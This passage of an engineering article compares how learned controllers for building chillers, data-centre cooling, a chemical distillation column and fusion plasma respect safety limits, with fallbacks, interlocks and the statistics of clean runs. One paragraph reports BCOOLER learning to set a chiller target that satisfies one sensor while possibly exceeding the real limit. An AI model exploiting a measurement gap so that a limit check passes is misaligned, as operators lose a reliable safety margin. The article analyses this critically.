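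Some violations came from mistakes in the limits. Facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Others contradicted each other, so BCOOLER had no permitted setting. Several times the rule-based controller did something useful that BCOOLER's limits prohibited, and the engineers then relaxed those limits. Any count of violations from such a trial depends on which version of the limits was in force.

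The 45 °F limit also applied to the reading of one sensor, on the main supply pipe. The sensor inside a chiller sometimes read 2 °F higher than this main sensor, so when the chiller's target was 45 °F, the main sensor read 43 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the target to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues list this as an improvement, which it is if the main sensor was right. But if the chiller's sensor was right, BCOOLER had learned to supply water at 47 °F, which is over the limit.

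### Cold aisles at 25 °C

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. It sets the fan speed and cold-water valve of up to 11 air-cooling units per room. The controller could not experiment on live servers during training, so it learned from 15 to 20 months of records from the existing controllers.

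The limit is 25 °C in the cold aisles, the passages from which the servers draw air. In training, it appears only as a penalty in the reward. For each aisle sensor with a reading of T, the reward falls by a fixed multiple of

ln(1 + e^(T − 25)).

With temperatures in degrees Celsius, this term is 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 3.05 at 28 °C. It penalises temperatures near the limit as well as above it, but it does not jump at the limit. If nine of a room's ten sensors read 22 °C and one reads 28 °C, the terms add up to 3.5. If all ten read 24.5 °C, they add up to 4.7. This part of the reward therefore favours the first case, although only the second keeps every sensor within the limit.

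Zhan and colleagues chose the reward weights so that every term had a similar average size in the old records. They checked the temperature weight on a small test installation with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C. Multiplying this weight by 5 or 10 changed energy use very little, and no version exceeded the limit in six-hour runs. Two other learning algorithms exceeded it on the same installation, so the cooling task was hard enough for some learned policies to fail.

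In the data centre, the controller ran for over 2,000 hours during 2024 without the temperature exceeding 25 °C, but the operator at first allowed it to control only four units per room, while conventional controllers ran the rest. Its longest continuous test, which lasted 14 days, used this mixed setup. The paper's main comparison includes only about 79 hours in which the learned controller ran every unit, 24 in one room and 55 in the other.

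The cooling units used 14 to 21% less energy for the same server load. These percentages exclude the energy used by the chillers that supply the cold water, although Zhan and colleagues saw no noticeable change in the water's temperature or the speed of its pumps. Most of the saving came from slower fans. A fan's power is proportional to the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower cuts its power by 27%. The controller compensated by opening the water valves slightly, and in a two-day comparison the cold aisles were slightly cooler than before, so the energy saving did not use up the temperature margin.

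That margin matters because the system reacts slowly. To avoid abrupt changes, it sends each unit the average of the policy's last five outputs, which are five minutes apart. If the policy raises a fan from 40% to 100%, the system first sets it to 52% and reaches 100% only 20 minutes later. A sudden rise in server load could heat an aisle considerably in that time. The system writes its commands directly to the cooling units, and the paper's description mentions no fallback controller.

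### Liquid level in a distillation column

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa (2022), a supplier of industrial control systems, and the plant's owner, JSR, reported that a reinforcement learning controller had done this task for 35 days. All of the product met the standard for shipment.

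The column's limits are on liquid level and product purity, and the outside temperature is a disturbance. The announcement says that the level stayed "appropriate" and that the product met "rigorous standards", but it gives no numbers or margins for either, so an outsider cannot tell how close the column came to a limit during the 35 days.

The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller had run for almost a year without problems, while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. It used 40% less steam than manual control, and the same model still worked after engineers modified the plant. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, then adopted the controller permanently.

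ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura described the safeguards in more detail in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. Engineers first trained the controller on a simulator. For six months it then only recommended valve settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, that would be about 17,500 decisions. Operators can catch a bad recommendation this way before it does harm, but they cannot see what would have happened if the controller had acted on it.

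When the controller took over the valves, fixed rules limited its outputs. The plant's alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action or shut equipment down when a required condition is not met. Operators could return to conventional control at any time. According to Sakura, the controller has run for more than four years without any problems related to the model.

The technology is also becoming a standard product. Yokogawa said in October 2025 that several such controllers were in service at a large gas facility of the oil company Aramco. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its CENTUM control system with built-in AI functions, on sale since 19 November 2026. During the trial, CENTUM already ran the Yokkaichi plant, including many of its ordinary interlocks, alongside separate emergency shutdown equipment. Engineers who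 use the new functions must ensure that a fault in the learned part cannot affect the interlocks in the same system.

### Which guarantees the operators claimed

The three cases compare as follows:

| | Commercial buildings | Data centre | Distillation column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited quantity | Supply water temperature, among 24 sensor readings | Cold-aisle temperature | Liquid level and product quality |
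| Threshold | 45 °F in the published example | 25 °C | Not published |
| How the controller applied it | Hard limits on commands, predictions for sensor readings | Penalty in the reward | Fixed rules on its outputs, details not published |
| Margin | One standard deviation of the predictions | No fixed margin | Not published |
| Fallback | Rule-based controller | None described | Conventional control, plus interlocks |
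| Length | Three months at each site, on alternate days | Over 2,000 hours | 35 days, then over four years of use |
| Violations | Some, about as often as the old controller | None | None reported |

Only the limits on BCOOLER's commands came with a guarantee. Luo and colleagues also state that BCOOLER meets the sensor limits if its predictions are correct, but this is weaker than the guarantee of a control barrier function. BCOOLER checks 15 minutes ahead and does not check whether a safe setting will still exist afterwards. If none does, the fallback takes over, but the water may already be too warm for any controller to prevent a violation. A violation causes some discomfort in an office building, but using the same design in a reactor would require a proof that the fallback can recover from every state in which it might take over.

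For the data centre and the column, the evidence is a record of operation. If violations occurred independently and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 28 days. Four clean years at the column would be compatible with a rate as high as one every 16 months. The records are good for energy saving but provide only weak evidence about rare accidents. The column's figures come entirely from the supplier and its customer, who do not define what they would have counted as a problem.

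### What conventional protection adds

A separate interlock can make such a record acceptable, because preventing an accident no longer depends on the learned controller alone. Sakura says that the controller in Yokkaichi "was never the only safety barrier". Its outputs were valve settings, so it could not change an interlock's threshold.

*AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) describes a similar division in PACMAN, a fusion control framework from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Learned models predict how the hot plasma will behave, and controllers calculate commands from these predictions. A final stage resolves conflicts between commands and enforces the machine's hardware limits before sending the commands on. The cycle takes about 20 milliseconds, so an operator cannot check each command.

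The researchers tested PACMAN in five experiments on the DIII-D machine in San Diego. In one, a policy trained by reinforcement learning had complete control of the heating. In another, a model predicted an instability about 200 milliseconds ahead, which left roughly ten cycles to prevent it. The article gives no values for the hardware limits and no count of how often the final stage intervened.

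Adding the second model to PACMAN took only days, and the researchers want to retrain and replace models from week to week. Each new model needs new tests, but the final stage can stay the same, so evidence about it remains valid. That evidence covers hardware damage but not plasma stability, which still depends on the learned models.

Interlocks, like learned controllers, have to allow for delay. After running at full power, the oven with stored heat has to switch off by 384 °F, so a cut-out that measures only temperature must always act at that temperature. When the heating rate is just 2 degrees per minute, the oven could safely go to 396 °F before switching off, but this cut-out would still end the bake 12 degrees early, however accurate the learned controller's model of the oven. A cut-out that also measured the heating rate could allow those 12 degrees, but it would have more parts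 that could fail.

The risk of overheating also depends on how often the learned controller triggers the interlock. If an interlock fails on one demand in 1,000 and the old controller triggers it once a year, the yearly risk of overheating is 0.1%. A learned controller that triggers the same interlock once a week raises the risk to about 5%. Operators therefore need to count interlock trips as well as violations. Luo and colleagues mention that BCOOLER was sometimes "kicked out" but do not say how often, and Yokogawa's announcements in 2022 and 2023 do not report how many alarms or interlocks were triggered.
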